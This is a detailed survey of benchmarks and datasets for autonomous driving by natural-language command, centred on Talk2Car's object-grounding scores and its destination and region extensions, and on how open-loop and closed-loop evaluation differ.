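# Benchmarks and datasets for instruction-following autonomous driving

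## What is a benchmark for driving by natural-language command?

A benchmark for driving by natural-language command is a standard test of whether a self-driving system follows a passenger's commands, given in ordinary words such as "turn left after the bus" or "let me out by the entrance". Researchers run several systems on the same scenes and commands and compare the scores. Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues (2019) published *Talk2Car*, the first dataset of freely worded commands to a self-driving car in which each command refers to an object in a real street. They had three practical reasons: much of the public is reluctant to get into a car it cannot control, a self-driving car sometimes hesitates when a passenger could tell it what to do, and sensors cannot detect a passenger's preferences, such as wanting to park in the shade.

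Ordinary driving tests measure whether a car completes its route, avoids collisions and obeys traffic rules, but not whether it does what the passenger asked. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car can meet all of those criteria and still end up in the wrong parking space. The paper defines the task as selecting and executing the behaviour the passenger asked for when several are safe, legal and physically possible and the route does not already determine which one to choose. If the command conflicts with safety or feasibility, the system should respond safely instead of obeying it.

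### One command from start to finish

Take the command "park next to the man on the bench".

The car first has to find the man. This is grounding, which means linking the words of a command to the objects, places and motions they refer to. The man is the referred object, the one thing in the scene that the command refers to. There may be four men and two benches in view, and the system has to work out that "on the bench" describes the man while "next to" describes where the car should end up.

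After locating the man, the car must still choose where to stop. "Next to" covers several metres of kerb, some of which may be a driveway or a bus stop. Two sensible drivers could pick different spots and both be right, which matters a great deal when scoring the result.

Then the planner, the part of the system that decides the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, has to plan a path there. Planned paths are short. *doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models over a common horizon of five seconds, with one position every half second. Pulling over for a man some way down the street takes longer than that, so the planner has to retain the goal through many successive plans.

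Driving the path is also hard because the car never follows its plan exactly, and a cyclist may appear or the man may get up and walk off. In *Talk to the Vehicle*, Sriram, Maniar and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by letting the car drive only a small piece of each path before it planned again from its new position.

A command is infeasible if the car cannot carry it out safely, legally or physically in the scene. The right response might be to refuse or to stop at the nearest lawful place. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "change to left lane" on a road with a single lane, where the system can detect the problem at once. Other problems appear only after the car has started to comply. If the bench is beside a pedestrian crossing, for example, the crossing might not come into view until the car pulls in.

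Most benchmarks score only some of these stages. Talk2Car covers the first, giving the system an image and a command and requiring it to mark the region that the command refers to. A system can get full marks even if it would then have driven straight past the man it correctly identified. The doScenes and doPlan datasets supply recorded paths to compare with a planned path, but no boxes for checking whether the model found the right man. LaMPilot-Bench, described in *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), does have a car drive in a simulator, but the language model reads a text description of the traffic, so the benchmark doesn't test visual perception. *Language2Drive* comes closest to covering every stage, and it keeps its few unsafe commands in a separate set. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) usefully scores the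 share of commands the system parsed correctly separately from the share it carried out, so a reader can tell a misunderstanding from a clumsy manoeuvre.

### What the driving model takes in and puts out

The stages need not be separate pieces of software, though Sriram and colleagues did separate them. One network translated the passenger's directions into a sequence of codes from a set of eight, such as "take the first left" or "do not turn right here". Another network chose the car's next target point on a map of its immediate surroundings, and a conventional planner drew a path to that point around any obstacles.

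Most recent systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which do it all at once: camera images and text go in, and a planned path or driving controls come out. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vega*, write such a model as a function V:

A(t) = V( I(t−T), …, I(t); A(t−T), …, A(t−1); L(t) )

Here I stands for the camera images from T steps ago up to now, A for the car's actions, and L(t) for the current command. In their model, an action is a small movement given by a distance forward, a distance sideways and an angle of rotation, and a sequence of actions makes a path. Without L(t), the formula describes an ordinary self-driving model, so one could say that a command benchmark is meant to test whether L(t) changes A(t) in the right way, since it may not change it at all. According to Zuo and colleagues, most driving VLA models either use language only to describe the scene or reason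 about it, or accept only a short, closed list of commands such as "turn left".

Models differ in their inputs and outputs. LMDrive also takes in lidar, a laser scan that measures distances. It outputs a few future positions for the car and a flag indicating whether the car has finished the command. Two simple controllers turn the positions into steering, throttle and braking. Other systems in the review by Cui and colleagues return a named manoeuvre, a written explanation or program code.

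A benchmark can test only models that produce the kind of output it scores. Talk2Car's measure can't score a model that returns only a path, because the path doesn't identify which person or object the model picked. Similarly, a benchmark that scores driving can't test a model that only draws boxes.

### The four parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark in this field consists of a scene, a command, a reference answer and a scoring rule.

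The scene is whatever the system gets to observe: a single photograph, a few seconds of video from several cameras, or a simulated street.

The command is a line of text, and it matters who wrote it and what they knew at the time. Talk2Car's paid workers watched a 20-second video, chose a moment and an object in it, and typed any command they liked, as long as it could lead a car to follow a path. For LaMPilot-Bench, annotators received a scenario with a goal already programmed in and wrote a sentence to match; senior evaluators sent back anything ambiguous. *doScenes* (Roy, Perisetla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "taxi test", in which the annotator watches a recorded drive and writes what a passenger would have had to tell a taxi driver to produce that drive. The result is a hindsight command, written by someone who has already seen the drive it is meant to explain. Zuo and colleagues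 automated a similar process for their InstructScene dataset by showing a vision-language model the upcoming images and actions and having it write the command.

In all of these, the answer existed before the command was written. This makes scoring easier, because each command is known to have at least one good answer. It also means that impossible commands are rare unless someone adds them deliberately.

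The reference answer is what a benchmark's makers consider correct, and it can differ greatly between benchmarks. For the man on the bench, it could be a box drawn around him in the image, the path a human driver took, or a stretch of kerb with limits on the car's angle and speed.

The scoring rule compares the system's output with the reference. The usual measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. For paths, it is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions. Some rules check conditions and need no single correct path. To pass a parking command in *Language2Drive*, the car must stay entirely inside the named space, at a valid angle and nearly at rest, for a required time. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) checks whether the car complies with each command and reports a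 pass rate for each command type. For stretches with a target speed, it also reports the error in the car's speed at the end.

### Where the scenes come from

Collecting drives is expensive, so most command datasets add text to scenes that already exist. These scenes come from simulators or from logged drives, which are recordings of real drives with sensor data and the path the human driver took.

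nuScenes is the logged dataset that Talk2Car and doScenes share: 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, with labelled three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes. Those boxes are what made Talk2Car practical, because a worker could click on a ready-made object.

nuPlan offers longer, continuous recordings for work on planning, along with a simulator built on them. NAVSIM is a filtered version of nuPlan with a simpler simulator, in which the other road users do not react to the car.

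*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Waymo end-to-end dataset, which has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, picked for rare situations such as debris on the road or an animal in the way. It has a command input of sorts, but the only values are "go straight", "go left" and "go right", and a program derives them from where the car went over the following ten seconds.

CARLA is an open-source simulator of towns, traffic and weather that produces the camera and lidar data a driving model needs to steer through it. HighwayEnv is a much simpler simulator of several vehicles on a road, for research on tactical decisions such as when to overtake. LaMPilot-Bench had to add its own intersections to HighwayEnv.

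The distinction between recording and simulation has recently become less clear. *Language2Drive* uses CARLA, but also AlpaSim, which simulates driving in three-dimensional reconstructions of real road scenes.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, the model predicts a path and a program scores it against the recording. The next image, I(t+1), comes from the human driver's camera, whatever the model chose for A(t). In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and I(t+1) depends on A(t). For example, if the car drifts towards the kerb, the next image shows the kerb closer.

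Shao and colleagues argue that "turn right" can only be properly tested in closed loop, because a car in the middle of a turn has to cope with the results of its own earlier steering. Small errors add up, and successive actions have to be consistent with each other. An open-loop test restarts the car from the human driver's position each time, so errors never accumulate. Roy and colleagues, discussing the doScenes commands, argue that open-loop evaluation also cannot handle a command that refers to a moving object, such as "follow the white van", because where the car should go depends on what the van does next.

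Open-loop tests also depend heavily on the recorded path. Xu and colleagues object that the recording contains only one path when several are often reasonable, and for part of their dataset they had experts rate three possible paths per scene. With the bench command, for example, a model that stops four metres short of where the human stopped may still have parked well.

Still, open-loop testing persists because it takes little compute, is repeatable, and uses real images of real streets. A closed-loop test is only as good as its simulator, and its traffic behaves as programmed. *RAD-LAD* (2026), a paper on planners that use rules and language, reflects this trade-off in its reasons for choosing nuPlan: CARLA lacks realistic logged driving data, and NAVSIM does not perform true closed-loop evaluation. NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It simulates a planned path and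 checks it for things like collisions and progress, but the surrounding traffic moves as recorded.

Where a benchmark gets its scenes does not determine whether its test is open-loop or closed-loop. nuPlan includes a closed-loop simulator, but the doPlan evaluation uses only nuPlan's recordings and is open-loop.

### Commands, questions and explanations

Several well-known datasets pair driving scenes with language but test question answering instead of driving by command. nuScenes-QA has about 460,000 question-and-answer pairs that a program generated from the nuScenes labels. NuPlanQA has multiple-choice questions about things such as traffic lights, nearby objects and what the car should do next. A model can correctly answer "is there a man on the bench?" without moving the car, so its score doesn't measure whether it could follow a command to park beside him.

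Explanation datasets describe driving scenes instead of giving the car commands. BDD-X pairs driving video with text on what the car is doing and why. DRAMA contains 17,785 scenes from Tokyo with written descriptions of the risks in them, and Rank2Tell ranks the objects in a scene by their importance to the driver. The text in BDD-X explains an action the car has already taken, whereas a command comes before the action and is supposed to cause it. Roy and colleagues named doScenes after the "do" operator in the mathematics of cause and effect for this reason. Hindsight commands are somewhat harder to classify, since the people who wrote them had also watched the drive first, but they count as commands because researchers give them to the model before it plans.

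### The main command datasets

| Dataset | Year | Source of scenes | Who wrote the commands | Size | What is scored | Open or closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk2Car, Deruyttere and colleagues | 2019 | nuScenes | Paid online workers | 11,959 commands | Box around the referred object | Neither (single images) |
| LCSD, Sriram and colleagues | 2019 | CARLA | Annotators, for routes already computed | 140 routes | Driving the described route | Closed |
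| LangAuto, Shao and colleagues | 2023 | CARLA | Researchers (56 command types), reworded by ChatGPT | About 64,000 training clips | Route completion and infractions | Closed |
| LaMPilot-Bench, Cui and colleagues | 2024 | HighwayEnv | Annotators, for goals already set | 4,900 scenarios | Reaching the goal, with safety and time | Closed |
| doScenes, Roy and colleagues | 2024 | nuScenes | Annotators who had watched the drive | 2,450 or 3,924 (see below) | Distance from the recorded path, in later studies | Open |
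| InstructScene, Zuo and colleagues | 2026 | NAVSIM | A vision-language model, plus rules | About 100,000 scenes | General driving quality | Open, with non-reactive simulation |
| doPlan, Roy and colleagues | 2026 | nuPlan | 19 licensed drivers who had watched the drive | 5,154 commands | Distance from the recorded path; direction of movement | Open |
| Language2Drive, You and colleagues | 2026 | CARLA and AlpaSim | The benchmark's makers | 64 and 30 pairs of commands | Each command, and both commands of a pair | Closed, with an open-loop extension |

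The sizes of LangAuto and *Language2Drive* are hard to compare because they count different things. A LangAuto clip is 2 to 20 seconds of simulated driving that a program cut and labelled for training. A *Language2Drive* pair is two opposite commands for one scene. *Language2Drive* first confirmed that a car could carry out both commands, using information hidden from the models under test.

The doScenes entry has two figures because its research group has published both. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) count 3,924 annotations in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, while the doPlan paper reports 2,450 commands for doScenes. Neither paper explains the difference, but it may come from blank annotations, which annotators could leave when a drive needed no command, such as a wait at a red light.

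## How does Talk2Car score whether the car found the right object?

For each command, a system tested on Talk2Car draws a box on a single image from the car's front camera. The score is the percentage of commands for which that box overlaps the reference box closely enough. *Talk2Sensors* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset recorded with three kinds of sensor, still describes Talk2Car and its three-dimensional extension as standard benchmarks.

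### Making the dataset

Deruyttere and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the commands. Five workers saw each nuScenes video, and each could pick any number of frames and labelled objects and write any number of commands. Two reviewers had to approve each command and its box, and workers earned a bonus for every approval to encourage varied and sensible commands.

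Talk2Car has 11,959 commands for 9,217 images. The images come from 850 of the 1,000 nuScenes videos, because the labels for the nuScenes test videos are not public. The commands average 11 words, compared with 3.6 for the descriptions in RefCOCO, an older dataset of everyday photographs (a typical one is "woman on right in white shirt"). Some Talk2Car commands include remarks that don't help to find the object, such as "she might want a lift". Some call a pedestrian "my friend" or "my son", so the system has to work out which pedestrian is meant from the rest of the command.

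Each image contains an average of 10.7 labelled objects, of which 4.27 belong to the same class as the referred object. Recognising that the passenger means a car, for example, is therefore often not enough to identify which car.

Deruyttere and colleagues limited each command to one referred object to keep the task simpler. In one command, a passenger tells the car to park behind a silver car, next to a lamppost with an orange sign. The silver car is the referred object, so a system isn't scored on finding the lamppost, though the lamppost may help it pick the right silver car.

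The training set has 8,349 commands, the validation set (for choosing a model's settings) has 1,163, and the test set has 2,447. All commands from one video are in the same set, so a model isn't tested on a street it trained on. The three sets have similar mixtures of weather, time of day, and left-hand and right-hand traffic.

### When a box counts as correct

Talk2Car measures overlap by IoU, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box around a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and 150 pixels high, an area of 9,000 square pixels, and the system draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 45 × 150 = 6,750 square pixels and together cover 9,000 + 9,000 − 6,750 = 11,250, so the IoU is 6,750 / 11,250 = 0.6. Talk2Car counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one passes. If the box were 25 pixels off,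 the IoU would be 0.41 and the box would fail, even though the system had clearly found the right person.

A box of the right size that is only shifted to one side can be out by up to a third of the object's width. In an image 1,600 pixels across, that allows an error of almost 100 pixels for a nearby car 300 pixels wide, but less than 4 for a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide. Distant objects therefore need a more exact box, and they are also harder to recognise.

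The threshold also gives a score of zero to both an inaccurate box around the right man and a perfect box around the wrong man, though the first mistake would probably do a passenger no harm.

Papers on Talk2Car call the resulting percentage IoU0.5, AP50 or Acc@0.5. The names come from different traditions in computer vision, but with one box per command they all mean the share of commands the system got right.

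### The first results

The best model in the 2019 paper, MAC, scored 50.51%, while the other three scored between 33.71% and 38.70%. MAC comes from research on answering questions about images. It processes a sentence in several steps, focusing on different words and parts of the image at each step.

Deruyttere and colleagues also tried some deliberately crude methods. Picking at random from 64 regions proposed by an object detector scored 2.05%. Always drawing the same box, in the position that best fitted the training data, scored 3.15%. Picking a random region whose class matched a noun in the command scored 9.70%. This last method reached 54%, more than any of the real models, when it used perfect boxes from the nuScenes labels instead of the detector's proposals.

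That result changes the meaning of the 50.51%. When all the objects had already been located, matching "truck" to a truck and then guessing was enough for about half the commands. Many scenes must therefore have only one or two objects of the target's class, even though the average is 4.27. Detecting objects in a street scene was a large part of what made Talk2Car hard in 2019, more so than understanding the language. In line with this, training the detector on more nuScenes images improved the weaker models by 2 to 5 points without any change to the language part.

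### Taking the command away

Workers don't choose objects at random. If they tend to pick large cars just ahead, a model can score well by drawing boxes around such cars regardless of the command. To check for this, Deruyttere and colleagues replaced the command with zeros in two of their models, so the models had to choose an object without any words.

| Model | What it compares with the command | With the command | With zeros instead |
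|---|---|---|---|
| OSM (Object Sentence Mapping) | Each proposed region by itself | 35.31% | 21.65% |
| SCRC (Spatial Context Recurrent ConvNet) | Each region, its position and size, and the whole image | 38.70% | 40.37% |

SCRC scored 1.67 points higher without the commands. That difference is small enough to be chance on a test of this size, so it doesn't show that the commands did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The model apparently got its whole score by learning from the layout of a street which object a worker was likely to choose. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers take SCRC's lead over OSM as evidence that spatial information helps with the task. The blanked-command test suggests instead that spatial information helps a model guess without understanding the command.

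OSM lost almost 14 points, so its score did depend on the words. Deruyttere and colleagues conclude that the images contain little bias if a model sees no global information. This seems a little generous, because OSM still got 21.65% with no words, no positions and no view of the whole scene. The average image has 10.7 labelled objects, so picking one blindly would be right about 9% of the time, or somewhat more often if the number varies a lot between images. OSM had presumably learned which kinds of object the workers favoured.

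A sensible baseline for a model trained on Talk2Car is around the 40% that SCRC reached without any command, rather than the 2% expected from random choice. MAC scored only ten points above SCRC's 40%. The paper reports results without commands only for OSM and SCRC, so it's unclear how much of MAC's score came from the commands.

A model still needs language to score high, because guessing can't reliably tell two similar cyclists apart. But a model's score could improve through better grounding or better guessing, and the only way to tell which is to rerun the test without the commands.

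### The 2020 challenge

In 2020 the Talk2Car team ran a competition on the dataset, Commands for Autonomous Vehicles (C4AV), at the European Conference on Computer Vision. *A Baseline for the Commands For Autonomous Vehicles Challenge* (Vandenhende, Deruyttere and Grujicic, 2020) describes a simple starting model for entrants. It turns each region and the command into lists of numbers, then picks the region whose list best matches the command's. This model scored 44.1%. *Commands 4 Autonomous Vehicles (C4AV) Workshop Summary* (Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2020) reports scores of 60.1% for MSRR, the best earlier model, and 71.0% for Stacked VLBert, the challenge winner.

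One entry, *Cosine meets Softmax* (Rufus, Nair and colleagues, 2020), came close to the winner with almost the same design as the starter model. It mainly swapped in stronger pre-trained networks for the image and the sentence, and got 68.7%. Larger image networks made little difference. Across all the entries, the organisers likewise found that a better language network mattered more than a better image network. This is some reassurance after the blanked-command test, because a better language network should not have helped if the models were not using the words.

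Teams in the challenge could submit up to three times a day and see their test score, so they could keep whatever happened to work on those 2,447 commands, a common weakness in competitions of this kind. Rufus and colleagues published test scores for 50 combinations of networks, ranging from 64.4% to 68.7%, and their headline result is the best of them. The organisers later checked for this kind of overfitting with 100 new commands that no team had seen. The winner scored 76.2%, and none of the entries dropped much. With only 100 commands, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the check rules out severe overfitting but not a milder effect.

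Both the 2019 paper and the challenge summary also report results on harder parts of the test set:

- **Distant objects.** Every challenge model did much worse as the referred object got further away. All the leading entries but one chose from a list of regions proposed by the same detector, and if the detector missed a small object, such a model had no way to recover.
- **Long commands.** Length hurt most of the 2019 models, perhaps because long commands contain more irrelevant chatter. By 2020 most models' scores varied by less than 1.5% with length, although one of the top three still declined.
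- **Short commands.** The 2020 models did best on the 50 shortest commands and clearly worse on the 400 shortest, even though the maximum length only goes from four words to six. The organisers had no explanation.
- **Several objects of the same class.** This is the closest thing in Talk2Car to a pure test of language, since the class name alone no longer identifies the object. In 2019 only the two models that reason in several steps held up. In 2020 the best model in the most crowded scenes, with more than seven similar objects, was one that took in the whole image and could use an object's relation to its surroundings.

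### Results since 2024

*Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports first place on the Talk2Car leaderboard for its model, ThinkDeeper, with a score of 76.64%. Before choosing an object, the model estimates how far away everything in the picture is and predicts, in an abstract form, how the scene will develop. The next best model in the paper's comparison, CAVG, scores 74.62%. On a test of 2,447 commands, scores near these have a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so the lead may be real, but it is small.

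The same paper also reports a score of 78.93% for ThinkDeeper on 2,048 randomly selected Talk2Car scenes. Its score on a random sample of that size from the test set should be within about a point of its 76.64% on the full test set, so either some of the scenes came from other parts of the dataset or something else differed between the two runs. The 76.64% figure is safer to cite.

*Language-Image Models with 3D Understanding* (Cho, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) is older but reports a higher score, 79.2%, for Cube-LLM, a language model trained on 9.6 million images with boxes and text and then fine-tuned on Talk2Car. Without the fine-tuning, it scored 46.3%. The paper mentions only the training and validation sets, so the 79.2% probably wasn't measured on the same test commands. The training data also included 40,000 labelled images from nuScenes, the source of Talk2Car's pictures, so it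 may have contained some of the test scenes with their boxes, though not the commands.

General-purpose models score surprisingly low. Liao and colleagues report 56.19% for Qwen3-VL-8B and almost exactly the same for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and they attribute this to a lack of spatial reasoning. In *LLM-RG*, Saxena, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the picture and the command and asked for a box. It scored only 39.23%, about the same as SCRC without the command.

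Saxena and colleagues also ran a separate detector and asked Gemini to choose from its numbered boxes, each with a written description of the object, instead of giving coordinates. Gemini's score rose to 63.78%. Much of its original failure was therefore in drawing the box rather than understanding the command. A box around the right car that falls below the IoU threshold scores the same as a box around the wrong car.

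In their own system, LLM-RG, a language model picks out the kinds of object that the command mentions, a detector finds candidates, and a vision-language model describes each one. A language model then chooses from the written descriptions without seeing the image. LLM-RG scored 67.91% on the test set with no training on Talk2Car, about the level reached by the end of the 2020 challenge.

An experiment with LLM-RG gives a rough idea of where the remaining errors come from. LLM-RG scored 64.72% on the validation set. Adding approximate distances from lidar raised this to 70.23%, and using the exact three-dimensional boxes from nuScenes raised it to 77.93%. So even when the system had the exact location of every object, it chose the wrong one for more than a fifth of the commands. Some of those errors come from misinterpreting the language, some come from poor descriptions of the objects, and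 some may come from problems with the commands themselves.

| System | Year | Trained on Talk2Car | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random region | 2019 | No | 2.05% |
| SCRC without the command | 2019 | Yes | 40.37% |
| MAC | 2019 | Yes | 50.51% |
| Stacked VLBert | 2020 | Yes | 71.0% |
| Cube-LLM | 2024 | Yes | 79.2% (probably validation set) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 2025 | No | 39.23% |
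| LLM-RG | 2025 | No | 67.91% |
| ThinkDeeper | 2025 | Yes | 76.64% |

The general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do.

### What a correct box leaves out

Rufus and colleagues show their model succeeding on the command "Wait for this bus to pass, then turn left here. I mean right sorry". The model drew a box around the bus. Talk2Car checks only that box, so a car that turned left or pulled out in front of the bus would have received the same score.

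Most obviously, the score doesn't test whether a system understands the action in a command, so a system could ignore every verb and still get 100%. "Follow that car" and "do not move too close to that car" have the same correct box if they refer to the same car, and so do "park in front of that car" and "park behind that car".

A correct box also doesn't specify the destination. After finding the man on the bench, for example, the car still had to choose a stretch of kerb. The box doesn't give the object's position on the road either, because a box in a picture has no depth. The three-dimensional extension of Talk2Car fixes this by requiring a box in space, and Cube-LLM scores 64.1 on it. A later extension of the dataset adds marked destinations.

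Many commands depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as "take this parking spot after the car has left" or "do not proceed until this worker has cleared the intersection". The system is given a single still image, and the right answer is a box around the car or the worker as they are now. The test can't measure whether the system would detect that the car has left. The score also excludes the system's speed, although the challenge organisers reported it. Stacked VLBert took 321 milliseconds per command on their hardware, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four and a half metres.

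Deruyttere and colleagues split the passenger's request into finding the object and planning what to do about it, and deliberately tested only the first. They list the lack of paths as a limitation in the 2019 paper and repeat the point in their summary of the challenge. The 76.64% figure is therefore not the share of commands that a car could follow.

### The mother on the right, who is on the left

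In one example command from the 2019 paper, the speaker says "There's my mum, on the right! The one walking closest to us" and asks the car to park near her. The woman in the reference box is on the left of the picture. Deruyttere and colleagues knew about this but kept the command because people do make such mistakes.

There is a good case for scoring the car against the woman the worker selected, even though the command wrongly says "right". The worker selected her before writing the sentence, so it's clear whom the worker meant, and a car that stops for a stranger on the right has failed its passenger even if it did what she said. The rest of the command also helps identify the woman, since it describes her as on foot and nearer than the others. A system that weighs all the clues might reasonably ignore "right", as people often do when someone misspeaks.

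But it only works if the other clues are strong enough. If there were also a woman walking close by on the right, the system couldn't work out from the image or the command which clue was wrong, and a sensible driver would ask. Talk2Car has no way to reward asking. The system has to draw one box, and a model that reads the command carefully may lose the mark to one that just tends to pick pedestrians on the left. This is plausible because the referred objects in Talk2Car tend to be on the left of the image.

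Rufus and colleagues found a different problem in the command "pass the car on the right". The passenger made no mistake, but there were two cars on the right, and the passenger's car could have overtaken either. The dataset accepts only one, so even a perfect system has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

The two-reviewer check may not catch such cases. The reviewers judged whether a command and its box were correct together, which is easier than finding the object from the command alone. A stricter check would show new people the picture and the command without the box and measure how often they choose the same object. This would also give a human score to compare models with. Deruyttere and colleagues report scores for models and crude baselines but none for people, so it's hard to tell how close a model at 77% is to the best achievable score.

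A single reference answer therefore seems fair for the mother on the left, because the passenger had one person in mind and gave enough clues to find her, but unfair for the two cars. This may not matter much for ranking models, because they all face the same ambiguous commands. It matters more for the absolute score and for systems that check with the passenger instead of guessing. The 2019 paper listed dialogue about ambiguous commands as a future addition, and later work on Talk2Car lets the system ask the passenger questions.

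## How is a command scored when people disagree about where the car should go?

Suppose a passenger sees a friend on the pavement and tells the car "park near him". Even if it's obvious who "him" is, "near" is vague, so the car could stop just short of the friend or just past him, on his side of the street or across from him. Talk2Car avoids this problem because its task is only to draw a box around the friend. Two extensions from 2021 add destinations on the road to Talk2Car's scenes. One records three people's choices separately, and the other marks every acceptable place as a region.

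### Three workers and a map

*Predicting Physical World Destinations for Commands Given to Self-Driving Cars* (Grujicic, Deruyttere and colleagues, 2021) introduced Talk2Car-Destination. For each command, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers marked where the car should be after carrying it out. They saw the camera image and a 120-by-80-metre top-down map of the scene, with the object mentioned in the command highlighted in both. The car sits seven metres from the map's left edge and faces right, so nearly everything on the map is ahead of it. The researchers dropped about 0.5% of the commands because the object was off the map, leaving 8,301 for training, 1,159 for validation and 2,439 for testing. On average, the marked destination is 26.54 metres from the car.

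The workers also chose the intent of each command from 18 options, such as "park", "follow" and "overtake". The majority decided, and if there was no majority, more workers voted until there was one. Stopping and parking are the most common intents, each with about 19% of the test commands. Voting works for intents because workers can choose the same option, but three points on a map rarely coincide, so the dataset keeps all three.

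The workers could see which object the command referred to, so they could disagree only about the destination. Their marks don't capture any confusion over which of two cars the passenger meant.

Scoring the end position also suits some commands better than others. About 7% of the test commands have the intent "slow down", but a car can reach the right point at the wrong speed. Another command asks the car to honk at a friend while passing him, and the car can get full marks without honking.

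### Distance to the nearest mark

Most of the models in the paper predict a probability distribution, which gives every point on the map some likelihood of being the destination. To score one, the researchers draw sample points from the distribution and measure how far each point is from the nearest of the three marks. For command i, with S sample points x and three marks y, the error is:

d(i) = (1/S) · Σₛ minⱼ ‖x(i,s) − y(i,j)‖

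The paper summarises these errors in three ways:

- **Average displacement error (ADE)** is the mean of d(i) over all commands. Despite the name, it involves no path and no time horizon, so it isn't comparable with the ADE of a planned path.
- **Median displacement error (MDE)** is the median of d(i), which a few very large errors barely affect.
- **Prediction accuracy (PA)** is the share of predicted points within a set distance of the nearest mark. PA2 uses two metres and PA4 uses four, roughly the length of a small car.

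Grujicic and colleagues also built their own model, the Physical Destination Predictor for Commands (PDPC). It takes in the road layout, the objects that a detector has found, a guess at which of them is the referred object, and the command. It then lays four grids of different fineness over the map, and every cell proposes a bell-shaped hump of probability with its own centre, width and weight. There are 4,590 cells in all. The predicted distribution is the weighted sum of the humps:

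p(y) = Σₘ πₘ · φ(y; μₘ, σₘ)

Here φ is the normal (bell-curve) density, μ is a hump's centre, σ is its width and π is its weight. The weights add up to one. Training minimises the average of −log p(yⱼ) over the three marks, so the model has to give some probability to each.

| Method | What it predicts | ADE | MDE | PA2 | PA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random road point | Any point on the road | 37.38 m | 37.35 m | 0.81% | 2.60% |
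| Pick Ego Car | The car's current position | 25.62 m | 21.61 m | 0% | 0% |
| Pick Referred Object | The position of the object itself | 9.04 m | 6.07 m | 6.60% | 27.96% |
| SinglePoint | One point | 8.15 m | 5.52 m | 13.41% | 35.88% |
| UnimodalNormal | One hump | 8.16 m | 5.61 m | 17.61% | 38.86% |
| MDN | Three humps | 8.08 m | 5.30 m | 16.82% | 38.42% |
| Adapted GoalGAN | A probability map | 8.65 m | 5.31 m | 22.60% | 43.09% |
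| Endpoint VAE | A set of points | 7.84 m | 5.22 m | 16.38% | 38.83% |
| PDPC, all humps | 4,590 humps | 8.21 m | 5.05 m | 28.45% | 47.56% |
| PDPC, top 32 | The 32 heaviest humps | 7.82 m | 4.39 m | 29.88% | 49.51% |

ADE hardly separates these methods. Pick Referred Object places the destination on the object mentioned in the command, such as the passenger's friend, yet its ADE is only 1.2 metres worse than the best model's. PDPC beats Endpoint VAE by two centimetres, far less than either method's margin of error. PA2 is more informative, with PDPC scoring 29.88% and Pick Referred Object 6.60%.

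PDPC's mean error is much larger than its median because some of its misses are very large. Many of these probably come from choosing the wrong object, since the system that picks the referred object is right for only 70.1% of the Talk2Car test commands. When one command said to park near the second car on the left, the system picked the first car, and PDPC chose a sensible spot beside it. Without a referred object, PDPC's ADE rose from 8.21 to 13.95 metres, so the destination score still depends heavily on grounding.

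PDPC's success may be due more to its grids, which keep track of where everything is on the map, than to its ability to predict several destinations at once. MDN can also predict several destinations, using three peaks, but it did no better on PA2 than UnimodalNormal, which uses one. Unlike PDPC, MDN compresses the map into one list of numbers.

None of the measures takes into account whether the predicted point is on the road. A point on the pavement two metres beyond the mark scores the same as a point on the road two metres short of it. In two of the paper's examples, Endpoint VAE predicts points that are close to the marks but outside the road layout.

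### Marking a region instead

*Grounding Linguistic Commands to Navigable Regions* (Rufus, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced a different extension, Talk2Car-RegSeg. The researchers themselves marked all the parts of the road in the camera image where the car could go to carry out the command, rather than collecting separate points. They could see the box around the referred object as they worked. Three students then checked that no feasible area was missing, and any region that fewer than two of them approved was marked again.

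The dataset uses Talk2Car's training and validation commands. Many of the validation commands are wordy or contain several actions, so Rufus and colleagues also wrote simpler commands for 500 of the validation images and used these as their test set.

The main measure is the pointing game. The model rates how likely each pixel is to belong to the marked region, and it scores a hit if its highest-rated pixel is inside that region. The score is the percentage of examples that are hits. The best model scored 58.03% on the original commands and 76.60% on the simpler ones, while always pointing at the centre of the image scored 5.07% and 6.61%. The 500 images with simpler commands are a random sample of the validation images used for the original commands, so most of the gain of almost 19 points should come from the new commands, which are shorter and often ask for less. For example, "wait for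 the moped to continue before we turn left" became "wait for the moped to leave".

A more lenient measure, Recall@k, counts a hit if any of the k highest-valued pixels is in the region. With k = 1,000, the best model reached 90.20% on the simpler commands. A thousand pixels is only 0.5% of the shrunken image the model uses, but a square patch of that size would cover about 113 by 64 pixels in the original photograph. Far down the street, that patch could cover several parking spaces, so the 90.20% is best read as the share of commands for which the model's prediction was in roughly the right area.

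The paper also reports overall IoU, which is the total overlap across all images divided by the total area covered by the predicted and marked regions together. The best model got only 30.61%, but Rufus and colleagues explain why this is a poor measure of the task. If three parking spaces of equal size are free and the model's prediction covers exactly one of them, the car would park correctly, but the IoU would be 1/3. In Talk2Car, an IoU that low would count as a failure, because each command has only one correct object.

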